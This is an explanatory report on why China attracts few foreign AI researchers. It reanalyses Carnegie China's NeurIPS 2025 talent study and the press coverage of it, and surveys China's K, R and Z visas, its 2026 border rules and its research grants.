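# Why China attracts few foreign AI researchers despite its incentives

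## What did the October 2026 reports say, and what did the study behind them measure?

China employs more of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers than any other country, but very few of them come from abroad. To attract more, the government has created a visa for foreign scientists and offered them generous research grants over the past two years. In October 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that few foreign AI researchers were coming even so.

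The figures in those reports came from a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, who traced where authors at a leading AI conference earned their first degrees and where they now work. None of the study's published takeaways evaluates a visa or a grant; journalists added the discussion of those incentives. The small number of foreigners in Chinese laboratories is consistent with the incentives having failed, but also with their having come too late to affect the figures, or having attracted a few people who would otherwise have stayed away.

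### How the story travelled

Carnegie China is the East Asian research centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Its office is in Singapore and Ma is its director, according to *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the web page for a talk Ma gave in October to the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR). The Carnegie Endowment published Ma and Yang's results on 23 September 2026 in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, an online feature comparing how many elite researchers each country produces, keeps and attracts.

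The first headlines were about China's lead. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) came out in Pakistan two days later. Stan (2026) gave much the same account in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, published on the technology site The Next Web on 28 September. The Information's headline was *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

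Reporter Zeyi Yang's article in the New York Times on 6 October opened by saying that the Trump administration had made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China had made recruiting the best scientists a national priority and "flung open its doors". The Straits Times in Singapore ran the article on 8 October as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Star (2026) in Malaysia ran it under the same title on 11 October, with a summary line saying that the AI boom had given local researchers good reason to stay but that China had yet to lure scientists from overseas "despite a government push".

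The Indian news agency IANS based *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), dated 12 October, on The Star's reprint of an article about the study. This distance from the study is evident in the opening sentence, which credits the study itself with finding that China struggles to attract foreigners even as it adds visas, grants and other incentives.

Ma and Yang list six takeaways, none of which concerns incentives. They write that China has become by far the largest source of elite researchers, that the United States remains a magnet for researchers from elsewhere, and that more Chinese graduates now stay at home. The other three concern gains in South Korea and Singapore and losses in Europe and India. Ma and Yang bring up government policy only once, when they suggest that more Chinese graduates stay because jobs in China's AI industry have become easier to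 find and American visas harder to get. They cite a 2020 American proclamation that suspends entry for certain Chinese students and researchers. In November, the Chinese news portal Phoenix summarised an article that Ma had written for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), Ma wants the United States to revoke the order that keeps Chinese graduate students out.

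None of this makes the newspaper story wrong, because "despite" means only that the statistic and the policy exist together. IANS goes further and infers that Beijing's efforts have had limited success so far. Supporting that inference would require comparing how many foreigners arrived before and after the offers. IANS also reports experts' caution that recent American visa restrictions and funding cuts may not show in the data yet, because many of the researchers chose their country years ago. The same caution applies to China's offers, which are also recent.

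### How Ma and Yang counted

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly event where machine-learning researchers present papers selected by reviewers. Ma and Yang count anyone with an accepted paper as an elite researcher, one of the "Navy Seals" of the field. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for 2025. Ma and Yang traced about 40 percent of those authors, or 10,280 people according to The News International.

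The career histories came from OpenReview, where NeurIPS takes submissions and researchers enter their own education and jobs. Stan reports that AI coding tools helped process the histories and that people checked the results. The study uses the country of each person's undergraduate degree as a proxy for their origin, and the country of their current affiliation as a proxy for their workplace. The shares, retention rates and balances between countries are all calculated from the number of people with each combination of origin and workplace.

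Ma and Yang report a net "brain gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net "brain drain" of 1,729 for China. Of the 10,280 researchers, 57 percent (about 5,860) took their first degree in China, and just under 41 percent (about 4,170) work there. The difference is roughly 1,690, and rounding in the percentages explains the gap between that and 1,729. The drain figure therefore compares stocks, or the number of people in a place at one date, so someone who left China in 2009 counts the same as someone who left last year. A flow would count the people who moved during a set period.

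Readers of the October reports could easily have missed this, because IANS reported a 30-to-1 ratio between two such standing groups as a count of people who "made the reverse move" from America to China. Ma and Yang invite the misreading a little by calling the ratio a balance of talent "flows".

Carnegie China's study takes its design from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a project of MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that closed in 2025. The tracker had one edition on the NeurIPS authors of 2019 and another on those of 2022. Ma and Yang call their study version 3.0 and write that they kept the same methodology so that readers can compare 2025 with 2022. Journalists had already drawn contrasting conclusions from MacroPolo's work. In 2019, MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* described the problem as brain drain, because most Chinese AI researchers lived abroad.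 Five years later, the magazine's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) reported that they were increasingly staying in China.

The definition of "elite" has broadened. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the tracker, applied the term only to the 113 authors whose papers NeurIPS had picked for oral presentation in 2018, and called the other 3,824 authors "upper-tier". Chinese-born researchers made up about 9 percent of the first group and about 25 percent of the second. Ma and Yang count everyone with an accepted paper as elite, and the conference now has between six and seven times as many authors as in 2018. Their count is therefore a better guide to the breadth of a country's research force than to its very top.

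The 2025 edition also selected people differently from the 2022 edition, which used a much smaller random sample. Larger random samples have smaller margins of error. If Ma and Yang had drawn their 10,280 people at random, the usual margin of error on a figure like 41 percent would be less than one percentage point either way. MacroPolo's 2019 estimates of where Chinese authors studied and worked were based on 69 people, with a margin of nearly eight points, and one of them was based on 14 people, with a margin of 22 points.

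But the sample may be unrepresentative despite its size. Stan describes the traced authors as people with full career histories. If authors needed a complete OpenReview profile to be included, the results favour people who complete their profiles, and graduates of Chinese universities may be more or less likely than others to do so. The Economist's own count of NeurIPS authors provides a rough check. As 凤凰网 reports, it found that 51 percent of those at the 2025 conference had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives the same count as half. Ma and Yang put the share at 57 percent. The two counts agree on the direction of change and on China's first place, but the six-point gap is far larger than random sampling error would produce in so large a sample, so it seems wise to treat any single percentage here as accurate only to within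 several points.

### Who counts as foreign

An undergraduate degree is a convenient marker of origin because nearly every career history includes one. But the country where a researcher earned that degree may not match their nationality or birthplace, which is what most people mean by "foreign". Metz and Tan (2025), for instance, counted by birthplace in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* when they reported that seven of the first 11 researchers named to Meta's Superintelligence Lab were born in China. Three invented careers show where the two ways of counting give different results.

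Liu, a hypothetical researcher, grows up in Wuhan, takes a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Stanford, spends six years at Google in California and then joins a start-up in Beijing. The study classifies researchers only by where they took their first degree and where they work now, so Liu counts as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China. Liu is in the same category as a classmate who never left Beijing, and raises China's retention rate just as much. Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, is a real example. The News International notes that Yang took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then went back to China to found the company.

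Under the rule, a Chinese citizen who leaves Shanghai at eighteen for the University of Michigan, graduates, and returns to China for a job in Hangzhou is a US-origin researcher working in China. The statistics therefore count this person among the few Americans whom China has attracted.

The study defines a researcher's origin by the country where they earned their first degree. An Indian engineer who has a bachelor's degree from an Indian Institute of Technology and works in Beijing counts as an Indian-origin researcher in China, which matches ordinary usage. If she had earned that degree at Peking University, she would count as Chinese-origin, whatever her passport.

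A foreign-origin researcher is someone who works in one country but took an undergraduate degree in another, like Zhao and Priya. A returnee is a Chinese-origin researcher who studied or worked abroad and went back, like Liu. A government can therefore recruit very successfully abroad and still bring in almost no foreign-origin researchers, if the people who accept are returnees.

The rule overcounts foreigners in China by including Chinese citizens with foreign bachelor's degrees, and undercounts them by leaving out foreigners with Chinese bachelor's degrees. MacroPolo knew about people like Zhao in 2019 and used the location of an author's high school when it could find it. Otherwise, it counted a Chinese-born graduate of an American college as American. It is hard to tell which error is larger among NeurIPS authors, but many Chinese students have gone abroad for bachelor's degrees, so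 the true number of foreigners in Chinese AI is probably, if anything, lower than the rule's count.

A study can identify returnees only by following the same people over time. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a separate Carnegie study, did this. According to KrASIA, an Asian technology news site, it followed 100 Chinese researchers who belonged to American organisations and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere. Ma and Yang's grid would not distinguish those ten from people who had spent their whole careers in China.

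A researcher's workplace, like their origin, depends on the conventions used to classify it. In 2019 MacroPolo classified employers by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, counted as working for an American institution. That laboratory is a significant exception. According to 凤凰网, Kaiming He and colleagues wrote their paper on deep residual learning there, and it is the most cited research of this century by Nature's count. MacroPolo also counted institutions with headquarters in Hong Kong as Chinese, and it defined an author's current affiliation as the place where they were then studying or working, so its figures include doctoral students.

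These conventions could shift the count of foreigners in China because it is so small. The headquarters rule excludes a Canadian at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Counting Hong Kong as part of China adds the foreign staff of Hong Kong's universities, and counting students adds a Pakistani doctoral candidate at Tsinghua who may leave after graduation. The sample probably includes students, judging by the 2025 edition's ranking of institutions. Peking University ranks first, Tsinghua second and the South Korean university KAIST third, whereas Google ranked first in 2022, and doctoral students produce much of the research at such universities.

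### The headline shares

The table shows the result that made news in September. The bottom row is 100 minus the figures for China and the United States.

| Where elite AI researchers work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 41% |
| United States | 46% | 34% |
| All other countries | 27% | 25% |

The Information reports that China's share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent, while the United States' share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent and the rest of the world's hardly changed. These figures don't show that researchers moved from the United States to China, because they compare two different sets of authors, from 2022 and 2025. Many of the 2025 authors may have had no paper at the 2022 conference, and the number of researchers in the United States could have grown even as its share fell.

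Most of China's gain came from graduates of its own universities who work in China. In 2022, 46 percent of the sampled authors had a first degree from China and 57 percent of those worked there, which makes 26 percent of the whole sample. In 2025, the figures were 57 percent and 69 percent, which makes 39 percent. This group therefore accounts for about 13 of the 13.5 points that China gained. The September and October headlines can both be right because China took the lead with people its own universities had taught and needed hardly any foreigners to do so.

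Ma and Yang wrote that among researchers working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four points. KrASIA, citing the Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organisation, puts that share at 38 percent in 2022, so it should now be near 42 percent. IANS reported Ma as saying that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States went up, which could be read to mean that Chinese graduates have become more likely to work there. That likelihood fell from roughly 38 percent in 2022 to roughly 25 percent in 2025, calculated by multiplying each year's share by the number of researchers working in the United States and dividing by the number of Chinese graduates in that year's sample.

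## How many foreign researchers work in Chinese AI?

About 3 percent of the elite AI researchers working in China earned their first degree in another country, compared with about 65 percent in the United States. Both percentages are calculated from Ma and Yang's head counts, which appeared in Korean in Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026) three days after the study came out. The October newspaper reports used a different figure from the same study, a ratio of 30 to 1, which is easy to overinterpret.

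### The ratio of 30 to 1

Ma and Yang found that in 2025, 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States for every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China. Their sample contained 5,903 graduates of Chinese universities, of whom 21.2 percent, or about 1,250, worked in the United States. The 30-to-1 ratio therefore implies that about 42 graduates of American colleges in the sample worked in China.

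The Straits Times reasonably wrote that these people had made "the opposite journey", since each studied in the United States and now works in China. Neither the 30 nor the 1 includes returnees, so the "reverse move" that IANS described doesn't cover everyone who left the United States for China, though the phrase suggests it does.

There are many such people. Of the ten whom Sheehan and Zhuang found had gone back by 2025, five became professors at leading universities, two founded start-ups and two took senior posts at large technology companies. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the 356 people named as authors on the seven main papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Eighty of them had been affiliated with an institution in the United States at some point, and most of those 80 are now in China.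 The number of people who brought American experience to China among this one company's authors is about the same as the number of American college graduates working in China in Ma and Yang's whole sample.

A count taken on one date also misses people who will move later. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* covers 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations who published at NeurIPS or two similar conferences between 2020 and 2025. It puts the usual delay before a researcher returns from abroad at seven to ten years. The number finishing a doctorate each year rose from 164 in 2015 to 1,480 in 2025, so many of those now in America graduated only recently and may not yet have decided where to settle. The atlas warns that ratios taken on a single date can therefore look alarming. It is not known whether recent graduates will return at the same rate as older ones.

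Much of the imbalance comes from the sizes of the two groups. The sample contained 5,903 graduates of Chinese universities and, by subtraction, about 1,369 graduates of American ones, so the ratio would have been 4.3 to 1 if both groups had been equally likely to work in each other's country. But 21.2 percent of the Chinese graduates worked in the United States, while about 3 percent of the American graduates worked in China. A Chinese graduate was about seven times as likely to work in the other country, and multiplying 4.3 by 7 gives the 30-to-1 ratio reported in the newspapers. The sevenfold difference is still large, but it is the better figure for comparing individual choices.

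Ma and Yang also report that the ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, and they take the change to mean that the imbalance has shrunk. But the 2022 figure rests on very few people. That year's sample included 1,460 graduates of Chinese universities, and 31.8 percent of them, about 464, worked in the United States. A ratio of 46 to 1 therefore implies that the sample included only ten graduates of American colleges working in China. A random sample could easily have included 15 instead, which would have made the 2022 ratio 31 to 1 and shown no change.

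The ratio fell between the two editions because the estimated share of American graduates working in China rose from 1.6 percent in 2022 to about 3 percent in 2025. The 1.6 percent figure depends on those ten people. If that share had stayed the same, the ratio would have risen to about 56 to 1, because the number of Chinese graduates working in America grew faster than the number of American graduates in the whole sample.

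The evidence for a change among Chinese graduates is much stronger because it covers thousands of careers. The share working in the United States fell by a third, from 31.8 to 21.2 percent. By the same counts, Chinese graduates made up about 36 percent of the researchers in the United States in 2025, up from 32 percent in 2022. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives an older figure of 38 percent for 2022. Estimates based on that figure are several points higher and less reliable than these counts.

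### The 118 people in China

Of the 10,280 researchers in the 2025 sample, 4,174 worked in China. Herald Economy reports that 118 of these came from elsewhere, meaning they took their first degree in another country, and that 1,847 Chinese graduates worked abroad. The other 4,056 researchers in China were Chinese graduates. They make up 68.7 percent of the 5,903 Chinese graduates in the sample, which matches the published retention rate.

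In the study's takeaways, China has a net loss of 1,729 researchers (118 came and 1,847 left), and the United States has a net gain of 2,145 (2,300 came and 155 left). The Chinese figure is a poor measure of how well China attracts foreigners, because it mostly reflects the people who left. Even with three times as many foreign-origin researchers, China would have a net loss of 1,493.

The proportion of foreigners in the workforce is more useful here, and it can be calculated in a similar way for South Korea and Europe. Herald Economy gives the number of researchers working in each place, its share of first degrees and its retention rate. Multiplying the share of first degrees by the retention rate gives the number of home-grown researchers who stayed, and the rest of the workforce must have come from outside. The article lists Britain separately from Europe.

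| Where they work | Researchers in the 2025 sample | Of foreign origin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,514 | 2,300 | 65% |
| Europe, without Britain | 706 | about 310 | 44% |
| South Korea | 487 | about 35 | 7% |
| China | 4,174 | 118 | 3% |

The European figure covers the region as a whole, so it doesn't count a French graduate working in Germany as foreign and understates the true degree of mixing. Even so, Europe has a sixth as many of these researchers as China and more than twice as many from outside. South Korea also employs few foreigners, although its share is more than double China's. It had the second-highest retention rate in the study and has done well on AI talent in recent years, so a mostly home-grown workforce is not in itself a sign of failure.

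China's share would be fairly low under almost any policy, because 57 percent of the world's elite researchers have Chinese first degrees. That leaves only 43 percent for China to recruit as foreigners, while the United States can recruit from the 87 percent who studied elsewhere, including all the Chinese. A fairer comparison of how well the two countries attract researchers would count only people who are foreign to both.

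About 3,008 researchers in the sample took their first degree in neither China nor the United States. The United States employs roughly 1,050 of them (its 2,300 foreign researchers minus 1,250 Chinese graduates), and China employs about 76 (its 118 foreign researchers minus 42 American graduates). That is about 35 percent in the United States and 2.5 percent in China, a ratio of about 14 to 1. This seems a better summary of China's difficulty than the 30 to 1 ratio of Chinese graduates in the United States to American graduates in China, because neither country is home to these researchers. The ratio doesn't measure preference alone, because many of the 1,050 probably went to the United States for a doctorate and stayed.

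A rough comparison of figures from 2022 and 2025 suggests that the number of foreign researchers grew about as fast as China's AI workforce, or slightly slower. The 2022 sample had about 3,150 people, of whom 27.1 percent, or about 854, worked in China. About 826 of those were Chinese graduates, which leaves 28 people of foreign origin, or 3.3 percent of those working in China. In 2025 the share was 2.8 percent, but the difference is smaller than the sampling error.

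The 2022 baseline is less certain than the decimals suggest. Sheehan and Zhuang write that 28 percent of the 2022 authors worked at Chinese institutions and 42 percent at American ones, while Ma and Yang give 27 and 46 percent for the same year. It is unclear why these figures differ. One percentage point of the sample is about 30 people, more than the estimated number of foreigners in it who work in China. Using 28 percent would raise the foreign share in 2022 to about 6 percent. The two editions therefore rule out a large rise in the foreign share but little else.

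### The Economist's count

In March 2026, The Economist published its own study of the same conference, *China is winning the AI talent race*. Its journalists drew a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and used MacroPolo's method to examine the education of the papers' almost 4,000 authors. The study is a partly independent check on Ma and Yang, because it uses the same conference and definition of origin but starts from a sample of papers rather than from authors with complete career records.

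The two counts closely agree on the United States. The Economist found that roughly 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree and about as many had an American one. Ma and Yang's figures are 36 and 35 percent. By both counts, about 65 percent of researchers in the United States are of foreign origin.

The estimates agree less closely for China. The Economist found that 51 percent of the authors began in China, that 68 percent of those stayed, and that around 37 percent of all authors worked for Chinese organisations. Multiplying the first two figures gives just under 35 percent, which leaves a little over two of the 37 percentage points for people from elsewhere. That would make about 6 percent of the researchers in China foreign, twice Ma and Yang's share. But this estimate is imprecise because it rests on a small difference between two large rounded numbers,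 and rounding alone allows anything from 3 to 9 percent. Any authors whose first degree the journalists could not establish would also inflate the remainder.

The head count of 118 is the better evidence because it does not depend on subtracting one rounded percentage from another. The Economist's figures still make a foreign share much above a tenth unlikely, but they allow for one somewhat above 3 percent if authors with complete OpenReview records are unusually likely to be Chinese graduates.

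The Economist also found that, among Chinese NeurIPS researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. A laboratory in Beijing might therefore have quite a few researchers with American doctorates but hardly any who grew up outside China.

### Passports, students and companies

Sheehan and Zhuang call the first degree "a rough proxy" for origin, and its errors matter most when the group is small. If half of the 118 researchers with foreign first degrees are Chinese citizens who went abroad for college and came home, the foreign share falls to 1.4 percent. Foreigners with Chinese first degrees would raise the share, but it would take about 90 of them, or one in every 45 graduates of Chinese universities working in China, to reach 5 percent. Only a count by nationality would settle the foreign share, and neither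 Ma and Yang nor The Economist made one.

Some of the 118 are probably students. Digital Science, a data firm cited by The Economist, found that 47 percent of China's active AI researchers are students, against about 30 percent in the West. If the share is similar among foreigners, many of the 118 are studying for a degree and have not taken a job in China. The number who are established scientists hired from abroad is therefore probably well below 118.

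A larger worry, which The Economist raises about its own figures, is that one conference may misrepresent where AI research happens. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage its researchers to publish. Leading American researchers increasingly work in companies that keep their results secret. These differences would make China's total look too large relative to America's. They would affect the measured share of foreigners among researchers in China only if foreigners were unusually common or rare in the places that publish little.

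Percentages from NeurIPS may not hold for company staff, in China or in America. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 people credited on GPT-5, a model by the American company OpenAI, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors in the United States, 35 percent had a Chinese degree even when only first degrees are counted. The GPT-5 list includes marketing and design staff as well as researchers, which probably explains part of the gap.

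The best evidence on a Chinese company concerns DeepSeek. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. None of them was therefore of foreign origin by Ma and Yang's definition.

Johnston and Zegart found career records for 271 of DeepSeek's 356 authors. Of these, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and the other 126 had been affiliated with an institution abroad at some point. Any foreigners would be in the second group, but so would Chinese researchers who studied or worked overseas, and affiliations alone are not enough to tell them apart.

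Only ten of the 31 people who signed all seven DeepSeek papers were in the wholly Chinese group, which seems slightly at odds with The Economist's statement about R1. Both may be true, since an affiliation can be a job or a visit that never led to a degree, and R1's core contributors need not be the same people as the 31. Neither source identifies a foreign recruit at DeepSeek. One company cannot represent all of Chinese AI, but these sources show no sign of a large foreign staff that the conference figures missed.

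Ma and Yang traced about 40 percent of the authors at NeurIPS 2025. If the rest were similar, about 295 people of foreign origin working in China had a paper there. 凤凰网 cites Digital Science's estimate that China has 51,000 active AI researchers. If 2.8 percent of them had foreign first degrees, there would be about 1,400 foreign researchers in Chinese AI. This figure is very rough, and the real number may well be lower, because researchers who publish at a leading international conference are probably more likely than their colleagues to have moved between countries.

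## What does China offer foreign researchers?

The New York Times article that The Straits Times reprinted in October named two incentives, a visa for scientists and "lucrative research grants". The visa, called the K visa, is meant for young foreigners, but by mid-2026 the Chinese government had still not published some of its basic terms. The grants are older than the visa, and most of the large ones come from programmes that have mainly targeted Chinese scientists living abroad. Foreigners who have no Chinese family and don't speak Chinese can compete for some of that money, but they generally need a Chinese university or company to host them first.

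Visa officers and recruiters also mean different things by "foreign". *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026) explains that China does not recognise dual nationality, and that a citizen who has settled abroad automatically loses Chinese nationality on taking another. Suppose a computer scientist from Nanjing University becomes a professor in California and then an American citizen. A Chinese consulate will treat her as a foreigner who needs a visa and a work permit. Ma and Yang would count her as Chinese-origin, and she is the kind of person the talent programmes have mostly pursued.

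### What the government says it wants

Official statements about the K visa put more weight on exchange than on settlement. Two days before the visa came into force, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it would "facilitate exchanges and cooperation between Chinese and international young professionals" in science and technology, according to a report on the Shenzhen government's website. *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025), published in the state-owned China Daily, went a little further, placing the visa within a "more proactive, open and effective talent policy" meant to attract and keep skilled people from around the world. China Briefing, a business advice publication, cites the talent policy wording from the Communist Party's 2022 congress as background to the visa.

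The larger goal is technological self-reliance. Xi Jinping told scientists and officials in 2024 that China would become a strong and self-reliant nation in science and technology by 2035 (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds*, CNN). China could pursue that goal with its own graduates, returnees or foreigners. Miao Lu of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told China Daily that the K visa marks a shift towards finding talent worldwide instead of only among China's 1.4 billion people.

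### The K visa

China's cabinet created the K visa in August 2025 through two short additions to the country's entry rules. The first addition in the State Council's *The Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Administration* (2025) creates a visa for "foreign young scientific and technological talents". The second requires applicants to meet criteria that "relevant competent Chinese authorities" will set. The decree itself gives no age limit, length of stay or list of documents.

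According to China Daily, officials said that applicants for the K visa need a bachelor's degree or higher in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from a recognised university or research institution, or must be teaching or doing research at one. Eligibility depends on age, education and work experience. Applicants need no employer or host in China, and the officials mentioned no test of ancestry or language. They said the K visa would allow more entries, longer validity and longer stays than the twelve older types of visa, but gave no figures.

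It is less clear whether a K visa holder may take a job. Officials' list of activities for holders covers exchanges in education, culture, science and technology, along with related entrepreneurial and business activities, but not ordinary employment. The accounting firm KPMG nonetheless told clients that the visa opened a new pathway into China "for work purposes". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* likewise says holders can work without first finding a sponsor. But Wilde (2025), in *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?*, an article for a website that lists jobs for foreigners in China, interprets the visa as giving no formal permission to work and requiring a holder who finds a long-term job to convert to a standard work visa.

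Wilde is probably right, because even the older and more selective R visa does not replace a work permit. It would be odd for a recent graduate with no employer to have more freedom to work than a leading scientist with one. If so, the K visa is convenient because it lets a young researcher visit laboratories, look for a position or prepare a start-up without first getting an invitation from anyone in China, but this is much less than an offer of work.

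The word "young" is also undefined. Liu, in *China creates new visa for young STEM talent in national tech drive*, notes that two comparable talent programmes have age caps of 45 and 40. Commentators have mostly assumed a range of 18 to 45. Now Shenzhen's *China's New K Visa 2025*, a blog post for foreign residents, states as fact that applicants must be under 45 and either hold a science or technology degree from a top-100 university or work in a scientific or technical role at a renowned research institution. Neither the age limit nor the university ranking requirement appears in the decree or the officials' explanation, and the ranking requirement would exclude many capable engineers who have just graduated.

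These gaps have lasted. In December 2025 Wilde found that the official visa application centres did not list the K visa and that embassies had published no procedure for it. Seven months after the launch, the government had not published a formal age limit, a full list of required documents, a fee or terms for family members, according to *Thị thực tài năng toàn cầu mới của Trung Quốc*, a law firm's blog post. The version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Visa Application Instructions of the People's Republic of China* posted in August 2026 covers the twelve older visa types but not the K visa.

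Wilde notes that China announced the R visa in 2013 but published workable rules for it only in 2017. The K visa may follow the same course. If so, although the visa exists in law, many consulates may not yet know how to process applications in 2026.

### Routes for people who already have an employer

The R visa is for established specialists, and its rules are far more precise. The State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs issued them jointly with the ministries of foreign affairs and public security in *外国人才签证制度实施办法* (2017). Applicants must belong to Category A, the top tier in China's classification of foreign workers. The rules list scientists, leaders in technology, international entrepreneurs and people with scarce skills as examples. They have no ancestry or language requirements.

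An organisation in China must start the visa process by applying online to the provincial authority, which has five working days to confirm that the researcher qualifies. A consulate can then issue the visa within two working days. The visa is valid for five to ten years with unlimited entries, the state charges no fee, and the holder's spouse and minor children receive visas of the same length. A holder who takes a job in China must still apply for a work permit, with a contract and a medical certificate, and the local authority decides within three working days. The three official stages can take as little as ten working days in all, so paperwork is unlikely to deter a senior foreign scientist whom a Chinese university wants.

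Most other foreign employees use the ordinary work visa, the Z visa. The employer first obtains a notice that the authorities will grant a work permit, and the applicant takes this notice to a consulate. Some of these permits have salary benchmarks, and China Briefing's *China Foreigner's Work Permit Salary Benchmarks* (2026) warned in April that these were tightening and raising costs. Higher benchmarks probably matter little to a wealthy AI company, but they could make it harder for a start-up or a university department to hire a junior researcher.

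| Visa | Who it is for | What must come from China | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Young foreigners in science and technology | Nothing | No published terms |
| R | Specialists in Category A | Confirmation letter, through an inviting organisation | Spouse and minor children get visas of equal length |
| Z | People with a job in China | Usually a work permit notice, through the employer | Close relatives apply separately |
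| D | Permanent residents | Confirmation of status from the Ministry of Public Security | A wider circle of relatives may join |

A foreigner working in China can bring a spouse, parents, parents-in-law and children under 18 for a long stay. A permanent resident can also invite siblings, grandparents, grandchildren and adult children, according to the foreign ministry's instructions. But most Chinese work and study visas do not lead to settlement, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, and the K visa announcement described no path to it. The foundation contrasts the few foreigners who have permanent status in China with the roughly one million green cards that the United States issues each year. Citizenship is even less likely, because a foreigner who became Chinese would have to give up their previous citizenship.

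### The 2026 entry and exit rules

China has meanwhile tightened its checks on people crossing the border. A new regulation took effect on 15 September 2026, three weeks before the New York Times wrote of doors "flung open". Foreigners who apply for a visa or residence must give truthful information and cooperate when officials verify their identity and purpose, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). The authorities can turn away people who submit false papers, people with certain earlier border offences and people on China's sanctions lists. These entry bans last one to five years, according to Zhou's *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026).

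The changes should make little difference to an honest applicant for a research post, apart from more questions. Song and Guan consider the power to request electronic data one of the most substantive changes, since officials can now compare passport use, travel history and household registration across databases. This most affects emigrants who have taken a foreign passport and quietly kept their Chinese documents. They must resolve this before returning on a work visa.

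Another clause applies only to Chinese citizens, including returnees who kept their nationality. The commerce ministry and other national authorities can stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan stress that nobody can lose the right to travel merely because of their occupation or employer, but they list AI research staff among those who should take particular care. A Chinese researcher at an American laboratory might reasonably consider this clause before accepting a job in Beijing.

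### Grants, bonuses and housing

The Thousand Talents Plan is the best-known Chinese programme that pays researchers to come from abroad. Experts told McCarthy and colleagues that it often led professors to take part-time or research roles in China without moving there. American investigators came to see the plan as a way to take technology, and participants faced intense scrutiny. China then phased it out, "at least nominally".

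The plan's branch for younger scientists required more of its recruits and gave them more independence. Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, describes a University of Hong Kong study of the scientists selected. Before returning to China, they ranked in roughly the top 15 percent of researchers their age in the United States. An important reason for returning was the chance to have their own laboratory, team and start-up funds several years sooner than in America. In principle, that offer should appeal equally to foreign and Chinese researchers. The essay leaves open whether China can attract the best young people from other countries.

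Qiming, the plan's successor, places researchers in commercial technology companies. It typically requires a doctorate and work experience abroad, according to recruitment notices that McCarthy and colleagues reviewed and two recruiters they interviewed. One recruiter, who works in Jiangsu province and mostly finds candidates in Europe through personal contacts, said the programme had held an "unprecedented" extra round in the summer of 2025 only for people in the United States and Europe. The round selected people by where they were working, so Chinese citizens working there were as eligible as foreigners. The recruiter's province mainly wanted semiconductor specialists, though he thought the focus might widen to AI and quantum science.

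The main program for university posts is the foreign track of the Excellent Young Scientists Fund, which supports "outstanding young talent" from overseas. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, runs it. The foundation normally takes applications at the start of the year, but added another round in July 2025. Universities supplement the award with bonuses, housing stipends, help for families and priority access to research money.

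Wuhan University's offer shows how national and university funding can add up. In 2025 it invited "talents from all over the world" to apply for professorships, and its pay scheme reserved the largest sums from its research funds for people in robotics, AI and network security. The university promised to match national grants of up to 3 million yuan (a little over $400,000), so a recruit who won a grant of that size would have 6 million yuan for research. This money is for equipment, students and staff rather than a salary or signing bonus, and it depends on first winning the national competition.

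DigiBanglaTech's *China Champions 'K-Visa' to Court Global STEM Talent* mentions housing subsidies and bonuses of up to 5 million yuan (about $702,000) under policies that have traditionally focused on Chinese-born scientists overseas. Bikash Kali Das, an Indian student at Sichuan University, says in the article that China has strong schemes for bringing back people born there, but that "similar efforts for Indians are not as strong".

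These sums are lucrative, but China has competitors. Huxiu reports that the European Research Council, which funds leading scientists in the European Union, lets people who move there from elsewhere request up to €2 million, on top of a normal grant, to build a laboratory. That is about five times the maximum that Wuhan offers to match. The comparison is rough because both figures are maximums and money goes further in Wuhan than in Zurich or Paris. Still, a scientist who could win either award would not choose China for the size of the grant alone.

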